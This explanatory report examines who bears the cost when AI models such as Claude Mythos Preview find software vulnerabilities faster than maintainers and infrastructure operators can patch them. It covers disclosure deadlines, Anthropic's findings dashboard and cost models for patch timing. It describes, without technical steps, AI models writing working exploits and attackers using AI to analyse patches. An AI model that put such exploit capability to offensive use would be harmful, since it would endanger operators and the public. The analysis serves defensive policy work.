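# Who pays when AI finds software vulnerabilities faster: repair costs for infrastructure operators and the burden of early access programs on AI developers

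## What has to be done after AI finds a software flaw, and who does it?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the system's owner did not allow, such as reading its files or shutting it down. Nearly all large programs contain vulnerabilities, and for decades only a small number of specialists could find the subtle ones. In 2026 AI models became good enough to do much of that searching cheaply. The work that follows a discovery, which security engineers call remediation, did not speed up to match. Somebody still has to check the finding, write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. In critical infrastructure (power, water, hospitals, banking, communications and other systems whose failure would harm the public), remediation can mean stopping a service that people depend on.

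The cost is hard to assign because many parties share the work. A water utility is an operator, meaning it runs software that other people wrote. Some of that software comes from vendors, companies that sell programs or equipment and whose customers expect them to repair it. Much of the rest is open source, code that anyone may read and reuse for free. Its maintainers are often volunteers, and they may never have heard of the utility whose pumps depend on their code.

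### One flaw, step by step

In 2026 the US company Anthropic used its AI model Claude Mythos Preview to find a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that runs in billions of devices. wolfSSL's tasks include checking the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have used the flaw to forge a certificate and set up a fake bank site that looked genuine.

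The search itself needs little human effort. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and writes a report with a demonstration. A second copy of the model then filters out findings that are real but trivial. Whoever runs the search pays for the computing, and for wolfSSL that was Anthropic.

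A model can find a vulnerability without producing an exploit, a working method of attack that uses it. The model produced both for wolfSSL. It also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, but Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit. Someone has to assess how exploitable each flaw is before it reaches a busy maintainer.

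Anthropic hired six outside security firms to reproduce problems, judge their severity and write reports for maintainers. This checking matters because maintainers already receive large numbers of worthless AI-generated bug reports. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher has generally confirmed a finding before the company sends it. The figures on Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) seem inconsistent with that. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 1,862 findings that had gone through the firms and 3,225 directly, without the same independent check and with a warning that some might be false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but whether or not they asked, maintainers have to check these findings themselves and bear the cost.

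Next, somebody writes the patch, the software change that removes the vulnerability. Vendors assign salaried engineers and cover the expense from sales, while volunteer maintainers do the work in their free time. Anthropic attaches a suggested patch when its tools produce one, but the maintainer still has to decide whether it is correct and whether it breaks something else. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

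The wolfSSL developers have released their patch, but products that contain the library still need to be updated. If a water utility's pump controllers contain wolfSSL, the utility cannot simply install the new library. The controllers' manufacturer has to build it into their software, test the result and issue an update, and every other manufacturer that uses the library has to do the same. Anthropic's dashboard shows how many flaws have been "patched upstream", meaning at the source, and the company warns there that users may not have installed those patches.

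The operator's engineers then test the update on a spare controller to make sure the pumps still run, choose a time when they can take equipment out of service, install the update site by site, and confirm that each device runs the new version. They may also have to look for signs of an earlier attack, because fixing the flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it to get in. The operator pays for the staff, contractors and lost running time.

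If there is no patch, or the operator cannot install it yet, the operator can use a mitigation, a measure that makes the flaw harder to exploit, such as disconnecting the device from the internet. In *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats mitigations as temporary. It tells federal agencies to remove from their networks any products that no longer receive updates. An operator that follows the same advice has to buy a replacement.

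### How long a flaw stays secret

The finder and the maintainer normally keep the flaw secret while the patch is being prepared. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes the details only after an agreed period, which by long convention is 90 days. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after the patch, to give users time to install it.

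The deadline exists to pressure vendors, who might otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for years with little consequence to themselves. It can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Tech Brew recalled in *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* that in 2015 Google kept to its 90-day deadline and published a flaw before Microsoft could patch it. Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment.

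Two of the most prominent finders announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November 2026. From 2 February 2027, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used products, will publish flaws after 60 days, and from 3 January 2028 after 30 days (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days later, sets a deadline of 30 days for high or critical flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Both organisations already allow only about seven days when attackers are using a flaw.

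Both organisations give the same main reason. Keeping a flaw secret for a long time made sense when nobody else was likely to find it for months. Now, if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, and attackers use some of those other models. Anthropic reported that such rediscovery is becoming more common, though neither organisation published a figure.

Vendors objected that a hard deadline leads engineers to put bugs that have one ahead of worse bugs that don't, and that a vendor that knows it can't meet the deadline may stop trying. Project Zero took these objections seriously enough to phase the change in.

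The two policies differ most on infrastructure. Anthropic accepts that vendors cannot always fix hard-to-deploy software, such as critical infrastructure software, within 30 or 45 days, and it will negotiate a longer schedule. Project Zero has no such general allowance. It can grant exceptions where publication would cause very wide harm, but it has done so only five times in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

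### Why a patch also helps attackers

An attacker can compare the old and patched versions of a program to see which lines changed, work out what flaw the patch fixes, and attack anyone who has not yet updated. Project Zero calls the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap. Operators are in more danger during this gap than before the patch came out.

Comparing versions used to take skill and patience, which gave operators some time. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time. Carlini and colleagues tested one part of the attacker's job by asking models to write exploits for Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla had already patched. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. Because the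 models started with known flaws, the experiment did not measure how quickly an attacker could locate a flaw from the patch alone.

Evidence from real attacks supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that the company's threat researchers found attackers had exploited more newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The researchers attributed the rise more to fast, targeted use of high-risk flaws than to a large number of previously unknown ones. One of them, Kelli Vanderlee, said only that it was "possible" that attackers found it easier to have AI analyse patches than to search for new flaws.

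The finders disagree about whether to keep withholding details of a flaw after it is patched. Project Zero used to wait 30 days so that users could install the patch, but it has dropped that delay, which Silvanovich says creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic is keeping its own delay but shortening it from 45 days to 30. The delay probably still slows attackers who lack a strong model or the skill to use one. It does little against other attackers, and operators cannot tell which kind they face.

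### Restricted models since April 2026

Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits is also why Anthropic did not put it on general sale. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders, mainly large technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software, under an early access program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), argued that other developers would soon have models this capable, so defenders should use the time before then to repair what they could.

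That interval was short. By December 2026 such capability was common among leading AI developers, and OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI had offered large organisations counterparts to Mythos. Anthropic now sells its strong models to the general public, with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Security teams that pass its vetting can get versions with fewer blocks, under a scheme it expanded in October to three levels of access.

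### The public lists

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known vulnerability a unique number, so operators can tell whether a vendor's warning and a researcher's report describe the same flaw. The wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194. More than 400 organisations in 40 countries assign the numbers, according to the CVE Program. They include vendors, open-source projects and research groups, and they take part voluntarily. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the program and CISA sponsors it.

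The list of published software flaws has become too long for any operator to work through in full. One tracker counted 97,664 entries for 2026 by mid-November, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The security company VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4 per cent of them.

CISA therefore keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It adds a flaw when the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to, and owners of affected systems can take a clear action in response. An attack on a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to attract intruders, counts as evidence, but a researcher's published demonstration is not enough.

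US federal civilian agencies are legally required to act on the catalogue. In CISA's June directive (2026), the most urgent cases are KEV flaws that are on publicly exposed systems and that attackers can exploit automatically to take total control. By 7 December 2026 agencies must be meeting a three-day limit for fixing these flaws, and they must also check whether anyone has already broken in. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". CISA encourages private infrastructure operators to follow the directive but does not require it.

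### Two terms from economics, and the possible payers

The CVE list is a public good because anyone in the world can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude those who do not pay. Each user therefore has a reason to let somebody else fund it, and in practice US taxpayers do, through CISA. In April 2025, CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE came within about a day of lapsing before the agency extended it by 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. The two have since renegotiated the contract. The money now appears to come from a protected line in CISA's budget, according to sources in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026).

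An externality is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people who did not make it. For example, a vendor may gain sales by skipping security testing to launch a product early, and staff at hospitals that bought it spend nights installing patches years later. The cyber policy specialist Melissa Hathaway blames today's backlog of flaws on decades of such choices, in an article whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*.

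The table gives the cost that each possible payer meets first, before prices, contracts or public money move any of it to somebody else.

| Possible payer | Cost it meets first |
|---|---|
| Operator and its customers | Testing and installing patches, mitigations, and interruptions to service |
| Vendor | Engineers' time to check reports and to write and release patches |
| Maintainer | The same work on open-source code, often unpaid |
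| AI developer | Computing for its own searches, outside reviewers, and free or subsidised model use for defenders |
| Insurer | Claims from policyholders after a successful attack |
| Taxpayer | The CVE and KEV lists, and repairs to the government's own systems |

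## How cheap has finding flaws become, and how many get fixed?

In early 2026 Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total, and Carlini and colleagues reported several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet traffic.

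Anthropic had to pay for all thousand runs because nobody could have known beforehand which one would find this flaw. The successful run alone cost less than $50, which is far below the real cost of discovery. The average cost per finding was hundreds of dollars, and most of the findings were less serious. The search of the video library FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and found several important flaws besides the 16-year-old one.

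Ordinary commercial models can do some of this work too. Niels Provos, the engineer who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, described his searches in APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026). One investigation of a medium-sized program cost $30 with Anthropic's Sonnet model and $150 with the stronger Opus. GLM 5.1, a Chinese model that anyone may download, cost about as much as Sonnet. These prices are for one attempt, whether or not it finds anything. Provos knew where the OpenBSD flaw was and steered the model towards it, so finding that flaw proves little. His later searches are better evidence, because they found unreported flaws in widely used open-source projects.

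The newest figures come from the security company Forescout, which in November 2026 published a search for flaws in ten TCP/IP stacks, the software components that let devices communicate over a network. Infrastructure operators depend on these stacks, which are built into industrial equipment and medical devices. Siemens has identified affected controllers in three of its building automation lines. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Forescout spent between $1,200 and $2,300 on Claude models and confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them previously unknown. That is about $18 to $35 in model fees for each new flaw. Forescout's earlier investigation of such software, in 2020 and 2021, took roughly nine months of manual code analysis.

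Model fees were probably the smaller part of Forescout's bill. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation took about 80, and fewer than a third of the 312 candidates passed validation. At an assumed $100 an hour for specialists, validation would have cost about $8,000. These figures exclude the work of building the system, for which the researchers wrote 32 scanning rules based on years of earlier work. They had also already studied seven of the ten stacks.

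Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives a higher estimate of a few thousand dollars for a vulnerability worth acting on, which may not be severe. All of the estimates are much less than nine months of a specialist's salary. They differ partly because some give the cost of a single attempt, some the cost of finding any confirmed flaw, and some the cost of finding a flaw that matters.

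### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic's dashboard shows what happened to the flaws the company found in open-source code. Anthropic last updated it on 2 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still cited the same totals on 30 November.

| Count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any checking |
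| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged real |
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, with or without outside review |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers answered |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |

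Not every row is a subset of the one above, because 3,225 of the reports bypassed the outside firms. The firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers, leaving about 4,100 unreported. Some of these duplicate known bugs. Anthropic says it is holding back many real ones because it lacks the capacity to report them, so part of the backlog builds up before the findings reach maintainers.

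The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, but that rate probably does not apply to the roughly 31,600 they had not reviewed. The security company Echo thought the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, Help Net Security reported. The definition of a true positive is also generous, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes findings that duplicate others or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

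Maintainers can be much stricter about what they accept as a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, an open-source data transfer tool found in very many devices. He recounted in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the first Mythos report on curl listed five vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

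The project later signed up for OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends maintainers findings without human review. On 5 November it received an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low. Stenberg pointed out that the project had asked for the reports, and that somebody else would probably have found and reported the same flaws. By 9 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl had published 34 of the reports. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and still had nine to assess.

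Severity ratings show a similar split. Carlini and colleagues found that outside contractors gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Maintainers agreed with Claude far less often. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

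Maintainers know how people use their software, which the source code often doesn't show. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server as critical, but Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. An engineer who works through reports in the order of the model's ratings will spend time on some flaws that could have waited.

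### How long would the open reports take to clear?

In the 164 days between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reports rose by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532, or about 21 reports and a little over three patches a day. On 2 November, 4,458 reports had no recorded patch. If Anthropic had sent no more reports and maintainers had kept up the same pace, they would have needed about 1,370 days, or nearly four years, to patch the rest.

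The dashboard showed 421 patches when Garrity checked it in early September, which implies a fairly steady pace of three or four a day before and after that date. The share of reports that maintainers had answered fell from 91 per cent in May to 71 per cent in November, though some of the later reports had only just arrived.

Four years is a rough estimate and probably too long. The count of open reports includes false alarms and real bugs that maintainers have decided not to fix, none of which will ever get a patch. Maintainers also release some fixes without announcing them. Anthropic uses Claude to look for these but probably misses some, and it updates the dashboard only occasionally.

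Duplicates distort the comparison too. Anthropic found that many of its reports duplicated others, and it stopped counting the duplicates in its November update. This lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports, below their October levels. The May total may still include duplicates, in which case reports rose faster than 21 a day.

### Doubts about the data

The low number of patches made some security specialists suspicious. In June, Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand." He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

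In its May update, Anthropic gave three reasons why so few flaws had been patched. Most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period, the company was probably missing some patches, and maintainers had more work than they could handle. The first reason is now much weaker. Even if all 629 patches recorded by November fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, more than 960 of the reports made by then would have had no recorded patch after more than five months. Some of those will be duplicates or rejected findings, but Anthropic acknowledged in November that high and critical flaws had passed its deadline without being published, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

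Outsiders can check part of the record. For each of 7,349 findings, Anthropic has published a hash, a short code calculated from the finding's details. When the company later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that they haven't changed, which guards against invented or altered findings. The hashes can't show whether a finding that is still secret is correct, and most of the 37,966 candidates don't have one.

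Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, found that the public ledger of these hashes did not match the dashboard. In November, the ledger listed 217 findings as fixed, while the dashboard showed 629. Since September, the ledger's count had risen by 15 and the dashboard's by 208. Garrity's search found 442 CVE entries attributable to Anthropic, so the ledger's figure is probably too low. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in casting doubt on a rival source, but its comparison uses Anthropic's published numbers.

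The doubts are mostly about how many of the candidates are real and serious. They affect the conclusion about repair less, because the number of findings has grown much faster than the number of fixes by either Anthropic's figures or VulnCheck's.

### Why Mozilla could fix 271 flaws

Mozilla, by contrast, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times the number it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

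Mozilla was searching its own code. It employs engineers who know Firefox, it decides when to release a new version, and Firefox normally updates itself on users' computers. An outsider who reports a flaw to a volunteer project has none of these advantages, and the volunteers often lack time and money.

Other organisations that repair their own software have also moved quickly. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, its scanning product for businesses, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day. That is some thirty times the rate on the open-source dashboard. Anthropic gave the same explanation, that these companies were fixing their own code without volunteers or coordinated disclosure. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because many companies were working at once and Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were.

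Vendors also seem to be publishing more fixes. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos. Vendors usually disclose a vulnerability when a patch is ready, so the surge suggests that well-staffed companies can repair far more than they used to. Every operator that runs the software then has to apply each patch.

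### A model of the backlog

A queue grows when work arrives faster than people can finish it. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, applies this idea to vulnerabilities. In his model a system contains a pool of undiscovered flaws, *U*. Without AI, people find a fraction λ of the pool in each period, and AI multiplies that rate by *k*. Only a share θ of the findings needs action. The number of flaws that join the repair queue in each period is therefore

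*a* = θ × *k* × λ × *U*.

The repair team can fix at most μ flaws in a period. The backlog, *B*, changes each period by arrivals minus repairs, *a* − min(*B*, μ). The team keeps up if *a* stays below μ, but the backlog grows for as long as *a* is above it. A team that could handle twice its current arrivals can cope with a doubling of discovery, and any flaws beyond that add to the backlog.

When AI first searches old software, it finds flaws that built up over decades, and reports surge. Once those flaws are gone, people can find new ones only as fast as new code and new connections between systems introduce them. Faster searching therefore makes the surge earlier and steeper, but doesn't increase the number of reports in the long run. If most of the flaws now waiting to be fixed are old, the overload should eventually ease, but nobody knows how many flaws are left to find.

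The dashboard's rough values for part of the model are 21 reports and a little over three patches a day. At those rates, the queue would stop growing only if about 15 per cent of reports, or fewer, needed a patch. At curl, six of the 25 reports the team had assessed, or 24 per cent, were vulnerabilities. If every project's reports were like curl's, the backlog would still grow, but slowly. About 590 real flaws would have been waiting on 2 November, and maintainers could clear them in roughly six months. If the outside firms' 94 per cent applied instead, clearing the backlog would take about three and a half years.

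The true figure is probably somewhere between these two. Curl has had unusually thorough testing, so it has fewer serious flaws left, and the firms may have received the most promising candidates. The six-month estimate also leaves out the time maintainers spend rejecting bad reports instead of making repairs.

Faghani argues that overload makes repair worse as well as slower. When findings arrive faster than staff can sort them, dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. Attackers may also be using AI to write exploits sooner, which lengthens the time a flaw is exploitable but unpatched.

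He simulated networks of 260 connected systems, with flaws being discovered at eight times the normal rate, and compared doubling repair capacity with segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder cannot easily move from one part to another. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, doubling repair capacity left an average backlog of 0.33 flaws per system and a risk score of 0.66. Segmentation left 0.88 flaws per system and a score of 0.83. Using both gave a score of 0.62, only slightly lower than doubling repair capacity alone.

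In Faghani's published comparison, faster repair did better than segmentation on every measure, although he writes in his summary that segmentation can reduce the spread of an attack more than faster repair in networks of this kind. He makes clear that all the inputs were invented, so the simulation does not show how much a real hospital or utility would gain from either defence. The condition for a growing queue does not depend on the simulation.

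### Will AI-written patches close the gap?

If AI can write patches as cheaply as it finds flaws, repair capacity might catch up. Anthropic now cites models' ability to help with fixes as one reason for shortening its disclosure deadlines. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that OSS Scanner sends proposed fixes with its findings. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to fund patching and its automation, according to TNW (2026).

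The best evidence that this works comes from organisations repairing their own code. These include Mozilla, the Claude Security customers and Anthropic, which says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These numbers would be hard to explain if repair were still as slow as it was in 2025. But they do not show how much of the saving came from AI-written patches, because these organisations also had paid staff and full control over the software.

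However, writing the patch may be a small part of the job compared with testing and installing it. Many users run older versions, so someone may also have to backport the fix, which means rewriting it for each of those versions. TNW reported that a person must review and approve every AI-written patch from a scanning service that Anthropic announced in August.

The speed of repair in open-source projects gives this argument some support. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks. That average can include only flaws that had already been patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. The number of patches a day has barely risen since May. The patches Anthropic attaches may save less work than it hopes. Maintainers may also be working faster on each flaw but have less time for the project, or Anthropic may be missing more of the silent fixes.

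How much AI-written patches could help depends on how much of the repair work is writing the patch. If writing took 20 per cent of the total effort and AI did all of it, the same people could complete only 25 per cent more repairs. If writing took 80 per cent, they could complete five times as many. For staff who now produce about three patches a day to keep up with 21 reports a day, writing would have to be about 85 per cent of the effort if every report needed a patch. If only the share of reports that curl accepts needed one, about 37 per cent would be enough.

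Nobody has published a breakdown of repair costs that would show which of these cases is most realistic. The split probably varies a great deal. Writing the patch may be most of the work for a small library with good automated tests, but very little of it for a pump controller that a utility can take offline only twice a year. AI might also reduce the other costs, since Faghani lists writing tests, installing updates and reversing failed ones among the tasks that organisations could automate.

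Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for infrastructure because it considers infrastructure particularly difficult. Some of the flaws in Forescout's study are in discontinued devices whose vendors have closed or stopped supporting them. An AI model might be able to write a fix for such a device, but nobody would test it, take responsibility for it and send it to customers, so the owner has to isolate or replace the device.

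## What does patching faster cost an infrastructure operator?

When a vendor releases a patch, an operator has to weigh the risk that it will break working equipment against the risk that attackers will use the flaw before the patch is installed. Faster attackers make waiting more dangerous, so operators have reason to patch sooner. Patching sooner costs a water utility far more per device than it costs an office.

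### The items on the bill

Some of the spending comes before any patch exists, because an operator needs a current list of its devices and their software to tell whether a newly published flaw affects it.

| Cost item | What the operator pays for | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Finding out which software runs on which device | More devices, older records |
| Triage | Deciding whether a flaw affects the operator and how urgent it is | More published flaws |
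| Test systems | Spare equipment and staff to try out each patch | More types of device |
| Installation and overtime | Technicians' hours, some at night and weekend rates | More sites, shorter deadlines |
| Planned downtime | Lost output, or a backup service, while equipment is off | More shutdowns |
| Failed patches | Reversing an update and restoring service | More patches, less time for others to find the faults |
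| Replacement | New equipment where nobody will issue a patch | Vendors ending support |

An operator's triage costs grow with the number of published vulnerabilities, even if it installs no patches. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) calculates triage cost as the number of findings, times the hours each one takes, times the hourly cost of labour. The formula was meant for software makers and maintainers, but it also works for operators. Suppose that 5 per cent of CVE entries concern software a utility uses, and that each takes an engineer half an hour at $100 an hour. Triage would have cost the utility about $120,000 for the 48,150 entries published in 2025, and about $244,000 for the 97,664 published in 2026 by mid-November.

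Those inputs are invented, and real ones are hard to find. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that the expensive parts of remediation are working out what else a change might break and scheduling the upgrades, but it gives no measurements.

The best-known figures come from disasters and are a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary patch. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted English hospitals through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The UK health department later put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Operators fear that a patch could fail in the same way, although CrowdStrike's update did not fix a vulnerability.

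### Why industrial equipment costs more to patch

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical processes, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology compares them with office systems in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Office equipment typically lasts three to five years and industrial equipment 10 to 15, so much industrial equipment outlives the support for its software. Operators often have to plan an industrial shutdown days or weeks ahead, whereas they can restart an office computer overnight.

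The larger difference is the number of machines that one test covers. Suppose a company spends 40 hours testing a patch and then sends it automatically to 5,000 identical laptops. At $100 an hour, that is 80 cents a laptop. A water utility spends the same 40 hours testing a patch for the one controller at each of its 20 pumping stations, then sends two technicians to each station for an eight-hour day. That comes to 360 hours, or $1,800 a controller, not counting any lost pumping. These numbers are also invented. A utility with several makes of controller would have to repeat the test for each make.

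A shorter deadline is therefore cheap for most of the machines an operator owns but expensive for a minority, which includes the equipment that delivers the service. According to Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026), most instances of high-risk flaws are on non-critical endpoints, such as staff computers, which suit automatic patching. Qualys sells tools for this, but the claim is plausible, since most organisations have many more staff computers than controllers.

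### How long should an operator wait?

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) treats the best time to install a patch as something an administrator can calculate. The danger from a faulty patch falls with time, because other users install it and report problems, while the danger of attack rises as more attackers learn to use the flaw. An administrator who delays a patch may therefore be acting rationally.

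To measure the first danger, they examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, setting aside 24 that had no patch to judge. Vendors revised or withdrew 20 of the other 112 patches, or about one in six. Half of those 20 showed the first sign of trouble within 17.5 days, but the slowest took 500. Faults turned up noticeably more slowly after 10 days and again after 30, so they suggested patching at one of those two points.

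The chance that a patch breaks a particular operator's system is probably lower than one in six, since a vendor may revise a patch over a fault that affects few users. Administrators also have reason to distrust their own impressions. Shostack, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, observed in *Microsoft and Security* that they remember the bad patches and forget the ones that worked.

A simplified version of the trade-off needs five quantities:

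- λ is the chance, each day, that an attacker succeeds against this operator through the flaw.
- *L* is the loss from such an attack.
- *p* is the chance that a newly released patch has a fault that would disrupt the operator.
- *B* is the cost of that disruption.
- *k* is the speed at which other users uncover faults, so that exp(−*kt*) is the share still hidden after *t* days.

If the operator waits *t* days, its expected cost is

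*C*(*t*) = λ*Lt* + *pB* × exp(−*kt*).

Each day of waiting adds λ*L* in expected attack losses. It also removes some of the failed-patch risk, by an amount that shrinks as the days pass. The total is lowest on the day when the two are equal, which is

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln(*kpB* / λ*L*).

The ordinary cost of installing the patch does not appear because, overtime aside, the operator pays it whenever it patches.

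The table uses invented values of *p* = 0.05, *B* = $2 million, *k* = 0.2 and *L* = $10 million. It compares a daily chance of attack of 0.0002 with one five times higher.

| | λ = 0.0002 a day | λ = 0.001 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Best delay | 11.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Expected attack losses at the best delay | $23,000 | $35,000 |
| Expected failed-patch cost at the best delay | $10,000 | $50,000 |
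| Total at the best delay | $33,000 | $85,000 |
| Total if the operator patches after 3 days | $61,000 | $85,000 |
| Total if the operator patches after 11.5 days | $33,000 | $125,000 |

If an attack becomes five times as likely, the operator's best choice is to patch eight days sooner, but its expected loss still rises to about two and a half times the original amount. Most of the increase comes from failed patches, because the operator now installs each patch before others have had time to find its faults. If an attack becomes ten times as likely as it was originally, the operator's best choice is to install the patch immediately, at an expected cost of $100,000.

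A three-day deadline adds almost nothing to the cost of the more dangerous flaw, because the operator would have patched it on nearly the same day anyway, but it almost doubles the cost of the less dangerous one. In this example, a regulator that set the same short deadline for every flaw would make operators worse off.

Beattie and colleagues put the best time to patch where the two curves cross, the first moment when patching costs no more than not patching. The total cost is lowest on a slightly different day. With the first column's numbers, the curves cross on day 8.7, and patching then costs about $1,900 more than patching on day 11.5, when the total is lowest. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

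The most doubtful input is *k*. A value of 0.2 means that users find half the remaining faults every three and a half days. If half the faults took 17.5 days to appear, as in the 2002 sample, *k* would be about 0.04. At the lower chance of attack, the best delay would then be 17 days and the total $85,000. Users of popular software probably report faults faster now than they did then. But few other customers run the same controller with the same settings as a given utility, so *k* may still be low for industrial equipment. *B* is also likely to be high when the equipment treats water. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, who built a later model of patch timing, noted that using it in practice would typically require details such as how critical each system is.

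The model also treats *k* as fixed, although it depends on what other operators do. Operators who install a patch first find its faults for everyone else, and nobody pays them for it. If every operator waited for the others, nobody would find the faults and waiting would gain them nothing.

### What twice as many patches would do

At the lower chance of attack, 100 patches a year would cost the operator in the example about $3.3 million in expected losses, and 200 would cost $6.6 million. If an attack also became five times as likely, 200 patches would cost $16.9 million.

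Operators that have to shut down equipment to patch it can reduce this cost by installing several patches during each shutdown. Suppose that each shutdown costs $500,000 and that each waiting patch adds $2,000 a day in attack losses. Leaving faulty patches aside, an operator that receives 100 patches a year minimizes its costs by shutting down every 43 days, at about $8.5 million a year. With 200 patches, it should shut down every 30 days, at about $12.1 million a year. Doubling the number of patches raises the yearly cost by only 41 per cent because more patches share each shutdown.

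The estimates so far assume that the operator has enough engineers. If the engineers can install only 100 patches a year while 200 arrive, and they install them in order of arrival, the average patch released that year waits six months. The expected attack losses are then about $365,000 a patch, 11 times the $33,000 that the best delay would have cost. In practice, the engineers would install the urgent patches first and leave many others uninstalled.

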